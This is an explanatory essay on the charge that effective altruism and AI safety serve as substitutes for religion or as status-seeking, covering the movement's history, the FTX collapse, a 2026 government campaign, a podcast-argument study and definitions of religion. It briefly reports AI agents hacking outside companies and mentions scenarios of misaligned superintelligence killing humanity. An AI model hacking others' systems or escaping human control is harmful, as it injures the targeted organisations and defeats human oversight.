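# Effective altruism and AI safety as substitutes for religion or as status-seeking: the criticism and the evidence

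## Who is criticised, who makes the criticism, and what it says

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009 to 2011, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Many people are involved in both. Critics have long said that both attract people for reasons other than the stated ones, by giving their lives meaning, making them feel good or bringing them prestige, much as a church might. These critics range from left-wing magazines to the Pentagon. They make several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

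### Effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalists

EA grew out of philosophy departments and charity evaluation. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund managers set up, estimates how much good a charity does per dollar. Other organisations advise on careers, run conferences or make grants. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how effective altruists usually choose between causes. They rank each problem by its scale, by whether extra effort can solve it, and by how little money already goes to it. Malaria nets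 rank highly by these criteria, and by some people's estimates preventing human extinction does too.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, relies on that arithmetic. Longtermists reason that future people count as much as people alive now, and that there could be enormously many of them, so even a small cut in existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) may do more good than anything that helps only the living. Someone who accepts this, and who also thinks that advanced AI might escape human control, has a reason to put AI safety first. Many EA organisations have moved their attention from global poverty to AI in recent years, but many effective altruists have not. One whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed gave mostly to malaria and deworming charities, and described the expected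 values longtermists rely on as "kind of like magic numbers".

EA has no membership roll, but the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch it, speaks of tens of thousands of people in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that respondents were 32 years old on average, and that 69% were male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning. Taillandier and colleagues report from an earlier survey that most effective altruists are not religious.

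Worry about AI is older than EA and extends beyond it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines, but that people would benefit only if it were docile. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop today's neural networks, had long careers in the field before they began warning the public. Many researchers who test AI models or study their inner workings have no tie to EA.

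Still, EA and AI safety overlap heavily. EA funders have paid for AI safety work for years. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also cites *Time*'s finding that early staff and funders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had deep ties to EA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, both say they are not effective altruists.

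The third group is the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members try to reason better by catching their own biases, putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them when evidence comes in. Yudkowsky had already been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for years, so the subject was part of the forum from the beginning, whereas EA took it up later. Rationalists often give to EA charities and often work on AI safety, but someone can read the forum without doing either. A remark about "these people" may therefore apply to both a churchgoer who gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity and an engineer who has never heard of LessWrong.

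### Four claims in one

Many articles on the subject draw comments that combine four claims: AI safety is a religion for clever atheists who want to feel important, so there is no need to worry about it.

1. The resemblance claim: the movement looks like a religion in its beliefs, practices or organisation.
2. The need claim: people join because the movement meets a psychological need, for meaning or for a sense of being good.
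3. The status claim: people join, or choose causes, to gain standing in the eyes of others.
4. The inference that the work is therefore unsound: the dangers are imaginary, say, or the charities do less good than their donors suppose.

An invented case shows that each of the four claims can be true without the others. Suppose a group of villagers measures the cracks in an old dam above their village every week, and their readings are right. If they open meetings with a hymn to the river and often talk about the coming flood, but joined for the hourly pay and gain no standing from it, only the resemblance claim is true. If they have no hymns or pay and keep their membership secret, but are lonely people to whom the weekly walk gives a purpose, only the need claim is true. If instead the measuring bores them and they joined because the mayor invites crack-measurers to dinner, only the status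 claim is true. Finally, if a crew of contractors with none of these traits does the measuring and misreads every crack because somebody set the gauge wrongly, their work is unsound but none of the first three claims is true of them.

The example of the contractors also shows why the word "therefore" matters. A movement's work may be bad for reasons other than its motives. To argue that the readings are false because the measurers are lonely, a critic has to add a claim, for instance that lonely people see cracks that are not there, and then show that this happened at this dam.

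The claims also require different kinds of evidence. Comparing doctrines and customs can show how far EA resembles a church, but not why a particular person joined. To learn that, researchers would have to ask members or, better, follow people from before they joined. To test the status claim, they would have to look at what people do when nobody is watching or when a cause goes out of fashion.

### From a joke about nerds to the collapse of FTX

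The comparison with religion began as a joke among science-fiction writers. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "technological singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people would end the human era. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses the idea as "the Rapture for nerds", after the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the troubles at the end of the world. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012. In those years the joke was mostly aimed at people who looked forward to machines making them immortal.

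In the 2010s critics began applying the joke to fears about AI, most fully in a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. The claim about status-seeking comes separately from the economist Robin Hanson's writing on how much of human behaviour, including charity, is signalling. Academic critics of EA at first objected to what it does, and their objections don't depend on its members' motives. According to a survey of this criticism by Taillandier and colleagues, philosophers and political theorists object that EA favours individual donations over political change and casts the donor as a rescuer, while sociologists see it as another case of the very rich bringing market methods into health and development.

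Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had taken up "earning to give", the EA idea of seeking a high income to give much of it away, and had become the movement's best-known donor. In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and the company could not pay them. Billions of dollars of customers' deposits had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The FTX Future Fund, which had begun giving large grants to longtermist projects only that February, collapsed with it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

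The FTX fraud brought the criticism to a mass audience and gave critics an example of a donor who had loudly professed concern for humanity while committing fraud. It is weak evidence about why people join EA, because it concerns only one donor, and fraud on that scale is compatible with sincere belief, vanity or greed. It is better evidence of how much the movement's leaders had trusted a rich supporter. Attitudes to EA had nonetheless changed, and by 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar was describing it as the "secular religion" of Silicon Valley's elite.

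### The critics and where they stand

Critics on the left usually complain about power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including EA and longtermism, that they say drive the race to build advanced AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) presents EA as something Silicon Valley's elite embraced because it justified their hoarding of wealth. This is close to the status claim but distinct from it, because a person can want to justify a fortune without caring what others think. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) makes the resemblance claim by calling EA a "techbro creed", and says its excesses are far worse than gloom about AI.

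Religious writers, who don't use "religion" as an insult, tend to object that EA is a poor substitute that asks for sacrifice and has a story about the end of the world but has no God and little to say about forgiveness. Conservatives, religious or not, more often object to EA's impartiality. If a stranger's child abroad counts as much as one's own, family and country lose the special claim that conservatives think they have.

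Critics who want AI development to go faster mean something different by "religion". The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that fears of AI destroying humanity offer no testable hypothesis, and so are religious speculation instead of science. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of AI debates, breaks this argument down into its premises. Andreessen infers the likeness to religion from a supposed fault in the reasoning, not from a claim about anyone's motives. The label would no longer apply if the fears turned out to be testable, which makes this a better argument than most in this area, whether or not its premise is true.

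Former members criticise from first-hand knowledge. Some critics belong to more than one group; Torres, a critic from the left, once held longtermist views. Former members' accounts are probably the best source on how it feels to belong and to stop belonging, but a count of their reasons for leaving would be a poor guide to why others stayed. Present members also criticise the movement. One told Taillandier and colleagues in an interview that none of the main advocates of EA's causes had a professional background in them, and that critics had been right to say so.

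### The campaign of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, the Trump administration took up the criticism. The leaders of several large AI companies had just called for slower development, after AI agents hacked outside companies. President Trump responded that the fear of AI taking over was a hoax, and officials then criticised EA by name. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes their criticism as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

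In its post on X, "Americanism, not effective altruism", the Pentagon treated the two as rival loyalties and chose one, without making any of the four claims. When Trump used the word "hoax", he asserted the conclusion of the fourth claim, that there is nothing to fear, but did not infer it from anyone's character.

Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who oversees research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini reports that he also called the ideology "dangerous". Michael doesn't mention religion, need or status in these remarks. He does make the first half of the fourth claim by tracing the worry about AI to a suspect source, and he leaves the audience to conclude that the worry is mistaken.

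Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". This is the closest of these statements to the claim that effective altruism is a form of status-seeking, since a sanctimonious person makes a show of being better than others. But Hegseth was describing a way of putting pressure on the armed forces, not why people become effective altruists.

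David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term for organisations with EA links that push for tougher regulation. He had already used the phrase in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured by a $1 billion network of EA billionaires (Fortune, 2025). This is a claim about money and organised influence, so one can check it against grant records. Part of it is plainly true, because EA donors do fund many such groups. The claim that they manufactured the distrust is weaker. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and a movement of tens of thousands is unlikely to have persuaded so many people.

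A memo that reached the White House the following week went furthest. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. According to the article, the memo tries to portray EA as a "fringe, cultish collective" and Dario Amodei as foundational to the movement. It accuses EA of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and future people over the living. (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed animals, including shrimp.) It also says that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline".

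"Cultish" is the harshest form of the resemblance claim. The line about shrimp concerns values, and it exaggerates impartial ethics but has some basis. The word "pipeline", like Michael's "ideology", is used to discredit a belief about machines by pointing to who spread it. Need and status don't come up in the quoted passages. Of the four claims, the campaign as a whole therefore made the first clearly, once, and hinted at the fourth several times.

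In October Singer replied to the Pentagon that EA is simply about how to do the most good with the resources people have, and that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell have sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. If those estimates are roughly right, they are a strong answer to the charge that the charity work is for show. They have no bearing on AI, which had angered the officials.

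The campaign also did not split neatly along party lines. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, have signed a letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Effective altruists helped start Humans First, the group behind the letter, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, and some Trump allies suspect the group of being a front for big donors. Conservatives who dislike EA can still agree with what the letter asks, even if effective altruists helped start the group.

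### How often these arguments come up

Magazine essays and government posts make religion and status seem central to the dispute over AI risk. The study by Koçak and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, allows a rough check of that impression. They analysed 491 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, founders and writers. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each argument into its conclusion and premises, including unstated ones. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

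The researchers had 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. They grouped the arguments on each side by causal story, which gave 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones.

| Story in the catalogue | Side | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | pessimistic | 12 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | optimistic | 10 |
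| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting by itself | optimistic | 8 |
| Complacency and denial delay AI safety | pessimistic | 6 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | optimistic | 2 |
| Talk of doom is an error resembling religion | optimistic | 1 |
| Talk of existential risk comes from status anxiety | optimistic | 1 |

The religion story and the status story each come from one speaker. Each accounts for one of the 101 chains of reasoning behind the optimistic stories. Andreessen also describes speculation as religious, but his criticism is that it cannot be tested. The need claim does not appear in the existential-risk catalogue.

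The two lone speakers also made narrower arguments than the usual criticism. The first said that people who predict doom invent a mechanism when someone asks for one, and that this resembles the birth of a new religion. This combines the comparison to religion with a charge of bad reasoning, but doesn't explain why people believe. The second said that prominent men in science have often been the cleverest people around them, that AI threatens this, and that their warnings express that threat. This argument does go from a status motive to the conclusion that the warnings are unsound, but the motive is fear of losing status they already have, whereas critics of EA claim that people join a movement to gain status.

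People worried about AI risk also explain their opponents' views psychologically. In this catalogue, the entry on complacency and denial includes the claim that researchers and institutions play down the danger through motivated thinking, because the risks are unsettling. That entry has more speakers than the entries on religion, status and fiction combined.

The researchers compared optimists and pessimists on existential risk and looked for the premises where they first disagreed. About 40% of these premises were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and 11% concerned values.

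These numbers have several limitations. Fridman's guests lean towards science and technology, and a guest who thinks that people who worry about AI are merely lonely may not want to say so in a three-hour interview. The first step of the method kept only statements about AI's risks and effects, so it may have dropped some passing jibes about the people who worry. The podcast is also not a sample of opinion about EA's charity work. The data end in March 2026, six months before the Pentagon's post, which is too early to show any effect the campaign had on how people argue.

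## What counts as a religion, and whether effective altruism does

Few of Lex Fridman's guests compared EA to a religion, but the comparison is common in essays and books about EA. Whether it holds depends on the definition of "religion", which scholars have debated for well over a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes two main kinds of definition. Substantive definitions identify religions by what their followers believe in, such as gods, spirits or a sacred order behind the visible world, while functional definitions identify them by what they do for people, whatever those people believe. EA fits several functional definitions but almost no substantive ones, so a critic who calls it a religion and a member who denies this may agree on all the facts about EA.

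### Beliefs or functions

In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor gave the simplest substantive definition of religion, "belief in spiritual beings". Some forms of Buddhism, however, don't depend on such beings. A later anthropologist, Melford Spiro, therefore concluded that Theravada Buddhism is not a religion, but most scholars have preferred to widen the definition. Clifford Geertz, for example, required religious symbols and rituals to refer to a general order of existence, which could be the law of karma or a god.

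EA's lack of a god doesn't settle whether it is a religion, but it also lacks a cosmology. An effective altruist has to believe that some ways of helping do far more good than others, and that this should guide what people do. These beliefs leave open whether God exists, what happens after death and why there is a universe. By Geertz's definition, even intense rituals and feelings are secular without a picture of ultimate reality.

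Functional definitions identify religion by what it does. In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it by its power to unite people into a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich defined a person's religion as whatever concern organised all their other values. EA fits both definitions well, at least for its keenest members.

Durkheim's own definition of religion was stricter than the version critics tend to use. It also required the beliefs and practices to concern sacred things, which he described as "set apart and forbidden". Such things are hard to find in EA, whose members put a price on saving a child's life and compare it with the price of sparing hens from cages. Many people dislike EA because it sets nothing apart. The best candidate for a sacred thing is the survival of humanity. The political theorist Elke Schwarz warns, in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon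 Valley’s vision for AI?*, that people will do the worst things for something they hold sacred. That warning would fit someone who refused to weigh human survival against anything else, but the usual longtermist argument depends on weighing it.

The journalist Tara Isabella Burton brought the functional approach up to date in *Strange Rites* (2020). As Spencer summarises the book in the magazine *First Things*, Burton defines religion as that which provides four things:

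- meaning, which includes an account of what is wrong with the world;
- purpose, or a part for each person to play in putting it right;
- community;
- ritual, ideally of the kind that produces what Durkheim called "collective effervescence", the excitement of a crowd doing the same thing at once.

EA offers a good deal of meaning and purpose, and a community to anyone who wants one. It is short of ritual.

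Effective altruism also differs from the "Remixed", the groups Burton mostly writes about. According to Christianity Today's review, these groups include Harry Potter fans, followers of wellness and modern witches, who trust their own intuition and avoid institutions. Effective altruists learn to distrust intuition, and they keep founding institutions. Spencer objects that Burton's new faiths lack the universal morals, self-sacrifice and outward-looking vision that keep old religions going. Effective altruism has all of these, which makes it more like a church than most of Burton's examples.

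### The resemblances one at a time

In a September 2023 Vox essay, *Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged*, Sigal Samuel listed ways EA resembles a religion. Samuel wrote that EA builds a community around a shared vision of moral life, that it has prophet-like leaders, canonical texts, holidays and rituals, and that it promotes tithing and favours ascetic living. Much of the essay is about hopes of salvation through AI, but this list covers EA's practices and organisation, and some of the resemblances are much stronger than others.

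The pledge to give 10% of one's income matches the biblical tithe. Under a substantive definition, this is no evidence that effective altruism is a religion, because the tithe belonged to God and the pledge rests on no belief about God. Under Tillich's definition it is fairly strong evidence, since someone who gives away a tenth of every salary until retirement has probably let one concern organise the others. It is weaker evidence under Durkheim's definition, because church tithes largely paid for clergy and buildings, and so supported the moral community itself. Some EA money also goes to EA's own organisations, but a pledger who gives to malaria charities is buying nets for people outside the movement.

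The closest thing EA has to scripture is Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which compares ignoring a distant famine with walking past a child drowning in a pond. Members also read books by William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and rationalists have the Sequences, a long series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The historian Bruce Lincoln thinks a religion must have texts that claim an authority above the human. Singer claims no such authority in his essay. He argues from premises, and philosophy lecturers assign the essay for students to attack. The essay's role in the community is more like that of scripture in a church, because people who have read the same few books share examples and a vocabulary, but the same is true of economists.

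Another possible resemblance to religion is reverence for certain thinkers. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" to some rationalists. His main example, though, is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew that it might exist and failed to help build it. Epstein treats this as a larger and more influential belief community than an actual church of AI. Yet Epstein also reports that Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of it, saying that it had harmed some readers. It would be odd for a prophet to suppress his own religion's creed. The ban does show Yudkowsky's authority over the forum, although any moderator has some authority. Under a substantive definition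 of religion, a prophet also needs something to be a prophet of. Under a functional one, admired leaders count to the extent that they bind the group together, which varies in EA, since some members side with the leaders' critics.

Conferences are the weakest item on the list, since professions such as dentistry hold them too. Effective altruists hold several large ones a year, where people spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings about jobs and projects. These conferences help build a community, but they involve no belief and hardly any ritual.

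The Secular Solstice is the strongest candidate. Rationalists in New York began it in 2011, and groups in other cities now hold one each December too. People sing together and listen to speeches while the organisers put out the lights, leave the room dark for a while, and then bring the lights back. It has everything Burton means by ritual, and it probably produces some of what Durkheim called effervescence. It still fails the substantive test, since speakers often say that no god will step in to save anyone. It is also more a rationalist festival than an EA one, and many effective altruists have never attended.

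Members often tell conversion stories about reading Singer or MacAskill and then changing what they gave or what job they did. These stories fit Tillich's definition of religion, since he considered a change in a person's ruling concern a religious event. They don't fit Tylor's, because members came to believe an argument about charity. Vegetarians and marathon runners tell such stories too. A few people compare their own beliefs to religion. Émile Torres left an evangelical upbringing, took up transhumanism (the hope of overcoming the body's limits through technology), and has said that it filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). That is good evidence about Torres, but it concerns transhumanism, which most donors to malaria charities have no interest in.

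Religions of AI in the substantive sense do exist, but they look quite different from effective altruism. Epstein describes two cases that would fit Tylor's definition. One is Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities as a church devoted to "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil-rights fund, and revived it in 2023, saying that a couple of thousand people were involved. The other is the belief of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist whom Epstein interviewed, that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are the same thing.

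Epstein goes further in an interview with Religion News Service, calling the whole TESCREAL bundle "incredibly religious" and likening the quarrel between effective altruists and those who want to speed AI up to a fight between denominations. The philosopher Seth Lazar replies in the same article that the TESCREAL idea is polemical and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone.

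Brennan does allow that rationalists' dislike of Andreessen is a little like Lutherans' dislike of other Lutherans, and reports going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. It is unclear whether such a group meets Durkheim's definition. People who go to the same parties are a community, but it is hard to call them a single moral community when they disagree about whether their friends' jobs could cause human extinction.

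### Football supporters, environmentalists, Marxists and soldiers

Resemblances between EA and religion are easy to find. Columbia Political Review's *A Religion Without God* likens EA to Calvinism on the grounds that both justify wealth and take a long view of humanity's future, but the comparison relies partly on counting Elon Musk as a prominent effective altruist. A fairer test is to apply the functional definition to groups that hardly anyone joins to find a religion.

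Football supporters meet the criteria of community and ritual very well. They wear the club's colours, sing together in a crowd of fifty thousand, travel long distances to away matches and raise their children to support the club. Some ask for their ashes to be scattered at the ground. They show far more effervescence than EA does. They meet the criterion of purpose less well, since a supporter can't do much about the result.

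Like many religions, environmentalism has a founding text (Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*), an annual observance (Earth Day), and personal sacrifices such as giving up flying or meat. Moynihan points out in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, much as conservatives call "woke" politics a religion, and that people often make such comparisons simply as an insult.

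Many scholars have called Marxism a religion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who thinks this literature is too large to set aside. Marxist parties had canonical texts and heretics, and the Soviet party embalmed its founder, Lenin, in Moscow. The encyclopedia also cites authors who count nationalism, capitalism, white supremacy and anti-racism as religions.

Armed forces may be the clearest example of a functional religion. Recruits swear an oath, wear uniforms, learn a code of honour and a private vocabulary, and promise to die for the group if necessary. The dead get solemn ceremonies. The Pentagon, which set "Americanism" against effective altruism in September 2026, therefore represents a stronger functional religion than EA, and the nationalism it defended is another.

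Even ordinary office work may count as a religion. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) cites the sociologist Carolyn Chen, who argues in *Work Pray Code* (2022) that jobs in Silicon Valley have taken over much of religion's role. Critics who call fears of AI religious can face the same charge. Andreessen dismisses such fears as religious speculation, but The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) notes that his own manifesto sounds like a creed, with its repeated "we believe".

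If most committed groups meet a definition of religion, we learn little about EA in particular by showing that EA meets it too. According to the encyclopedia, a scholar who defines religion as whatever unites people or gives them direction will, by definition, find religion everywhere.

A critic can reply that degree and combination matter. Football supporters have rituals without much of a moral code, and a philosophy seminar has moral theories without rituals, but a group with many such traits at once is a different thing from a group with one or two. Philosophers call definitions built this way "polythetic": they list typical traits and require a certain number, without insisting on any particular one. The encyclopedia gives an example with five traits. A group with all five is a typical religion, one with three is a borderline case, and one with two might be a "quasi-religion". Here is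 a rough scoring of committed members of each group:

| Trait | EA | Football supporters | Environmentalists | Marxist parties | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in beings or powers beyond the empirical world | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ethical norms | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Rituals of worship | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Members expect to benefit from taking part | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes |
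| Members see themselves as a distinct community | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |

Several entries are debatable. EA gets a "partly" for benefits because it aims to help other people, although Singer and others say that giving also makes the giver's life better. But on any reasonable scoring, EA is a quasi-religion or a borderline case, with about the same score as football and a slightly lower one than the army. Some scholars require the criterion in the top row, which excludes all five groups from the category.

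The reply about degree works better when it concerns how much of a person's life the group takes up. Unlike a football club, EA offers advice on which career to choose, what to do with one's income, often what to eat, and what to think about the next million years. In their edited collection *Effective Altruism and Religion*, Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer (2022) raise the possibility that EA is quasi-religious because it is so "comprehensively life-orienting" for some of its adherents. That description fits a person who works for an EA organisation, lives with colleagues from the movement and spends every holiday at its events, but it fits poorly someone who set up a monthly payment to a malaria charity in 2016 and has hardly thought about it since. Churches have loosely involved members too, and Christianity is still a religion, but it can also be classed as one because it has a creed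 and a God.

A critic who has the first sort of member in mind would be more precise in saying that EA takes up too much of some people's lives than in calling it a religion. The critic could check that claim by asking how members spend their time and whom they know outside the movement.

### The complaint that it isn't religious enough

Manidis and Qureshi (2026), in *Rented Virtue*, agree that EA has most of the features of a religion: a clear doctrine, demanding standards, a community with its own language and institutions, and urgency about catastrophe. But they argue that it lacks the part that matters, which is forming people's characters through lifelong practice and discipline, and holding them to it when it becomes hard. EA, they say, asks its followers to calculate correctly and otherwise leaves them as they were. They call it a "Boy Scout badge", the writer Tom Wolfe's phrase for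 the museum boards and galas with which rich people bought respectability.

Their model of a real religion is English Quakerism. Abraham Darby, who began smelting iron with coke at Coalbrookdale in 1709, had Quaker backers, and when he and his wife died young, other Quakers kept the business together for their children. A Quaker who cheated a customer had to answer to his whole meeting, which could expel him. Customers knew this, so they could trade with Quakers across an ocean using contracts that specified very little. Quaker shopkeepers also posted fixed prices when everyone else haggled. The essay argues that these practices were extremely profitable only because Quakers would have followed them anyway, and that people who are honest for profit will stop when honesty is no longer profitable. The two writers conclude that only a rule people believe they have received from God will survive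 that temptation, and that "there is no secular alternative".

The part about practice is plausible. Years of dealing fairly with others, watched by people who know you, probably do more for your honesty than agreeing with an argument. EA has little comparable practice. The 10% pledge is a lifelong practice of a sort, but a member who quietly stops giving doesn't have to answer to a meeting of other members.

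The history is more mixed than the essay suggests. Quakers could leave, and many wealthy Quaker families drifted into the Church of England in the nineteenth century. The Wedgwoods, whom the essay lists among the great Quaker merchant families, were Unitarians. Lifelong formation evidently didn't prevent the collapse of Overend, Gurney and Company, a London finance house that bore the name of the Quaker Gurney family. It failed in 1866 owing about £11 million and set off a banking panic. Prosecutors tried its directors for fraud, but a jury acquitted them.

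Manidis and Qureshi rest much of their case on Sam Bankman-Fried, and they call his gamble with customers' money a faithful application of EA's reasoning. "Faithful" is too strong. Bankman-Fried did defend taking enormous risks when the expected value was high enough, but MacAskill and Ord had both warned in print, before the fraud came to light, against doing harm for the greater good. Another difficulty with the case is that EA is only about fifteen years old, so nobody yet knows what a lifetime in it does to a person.

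Manidis and Qureshi think EA hardly shapes its members, but the late theologian Markus Huppenbauer worried in his chapter of *Effective Altruism and Religion* that it might shape them too thoroughly. He feared that if improving the world dominates everything else, and people have no idea of a good life apart from morality, they would become "morality machines" and miss the meaning of life. Both views could be right about different people. Each rests only on examples and argument, and testing them properly would require following members for decades.

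### Effective altruists who already have a religion

Some people join EA without leaving their religion, which one wouldn't expect if EA were itself a religion in the ordinary Western sense. Roser and Riedener mention an active community of Christian effective altruists, a Facebook group for Buddhists and an initiative for Jews. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who considers herself an effective altruist, explained the movement on a Christian magazine's podcast (Plough 2023). This evidence isn't decisive, because many people in Japan take part in both Buddhist and Shinto rites without any sense of contradiction. But Christianity and Judaism require their members' whole allegiance, so those members have reason to notice a rival.

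The philosopher Lara Buchak, who is a Christian, writes in the foreword to Roser and colleagues' volume that she first assumed EA was a Christian movement, putting into practice the command to love one's neighbour. She then found that many Christians distrusted it. Some thought maximising lives saved per dollar turned people into a mass to be measured, and others thought effective altruists who hoped for space settlement and endless life were looking for salvation in the wrong place. Buchak thinks faith and EA do compete, since each requires a person to make most of life's decisions with one aim in view. She also thinks they have a great deal in common, above all the belief that one shouldn't live for money.

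Three contributors who compare EA with a particular faith reach different conclusions. Dominic Roser finds that Christians can accept all seven commitments he considers core to EA, and should use many of its insights to live out their faith. He sees one tension, which is that effective altruists try to take control of the future, while Christianity often encourages people to give up control and trust God. David Manheim argues that Orthodox Judaism can't accept the complete EA framework, because religious law comes first, but that evidence about charities can inform questions about giving under that law. Calvin Baker finds that Buddhists share EA's impartial concern for all sentient beings but disagree with EA about what would help those beings most, since the ultimate good for a Buddhist is to leave the cycle of rebirth.

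All three treat EA mainly as a set of views about how to help, which a believer can adopt in whole or in part. An Orthodox Jew could not treat Islam that way and remain an Orthodox Jew. This is fairly good evidence that EA need not replace a faith. It is weaker evidence about EA's actual members, because 86% of those who answered a 2019 survey called themselves non-religious, agnostic or atheist, and they may have had no faith to combine with EA.

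## The comparison of AI risk with religious prophecies of the end

The charity side of effective altruism has no eschatology, or teaching about the end of the world or of history. AI safety comes closer, because many people who work on it think machines smarter than humans could kill everyone, perhaps quite soon. Some critics only point out how much this sounds like the Book of Revelation. Others conclude that the warning is probably false because every earlier warning of the end was false. The resemblance is real, but it is strongest among people who look forward to advanced AI. The argument from earlier warnings depends heavily on which ones are counted.

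### Hopes of heaven and fears of extinction

The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books about robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found three elements in both:

- alienation, the feeling of not being at home in the world as it is;
- the hope of a heavenly new world;
- the transformation of human beings, who will need purified bodies to live there.

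The books were mainly by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men disliked the limits of the body and expected people to copy their minds into machines, where they would think better, live in a virtual world and never die, since a copied mind can be copied again. They trusted evolution to bring this new world about, which in Geraci's reading gives the same guarantee that ancient writers found in God. Geraci and Robinson later named Revelation, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch among the texts whose structure the two men had borrowed. Geraci (2010) also argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that such hopes spread in the West because apocalyptic belief was already everywhere there, while people in Japan often think about robots quite differently.

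*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends a similar scheme from people who looked forward to the machines to people who warn of extinction. Its six stages are a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue, and utopia. To fill them all, Thelot has to combine two groups. The prophecy that AI will free people from their mortal bodies comes from the optimists, and the moment of danger comes from the pessimists. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as necessary for paradise, whereas pessimists believe it would rule paradise out for good.

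Geraci's three elements fit the pessimists unevenly. Alienation may describe some activists, but it is a poor description of everyone who signed the 2023 public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) notes that the signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic. Few people have benefited more from the present world than the heads of AI companies. Chinese computer scientists also signed, which weakens the argument that the fear comes from a Christian upbringing.

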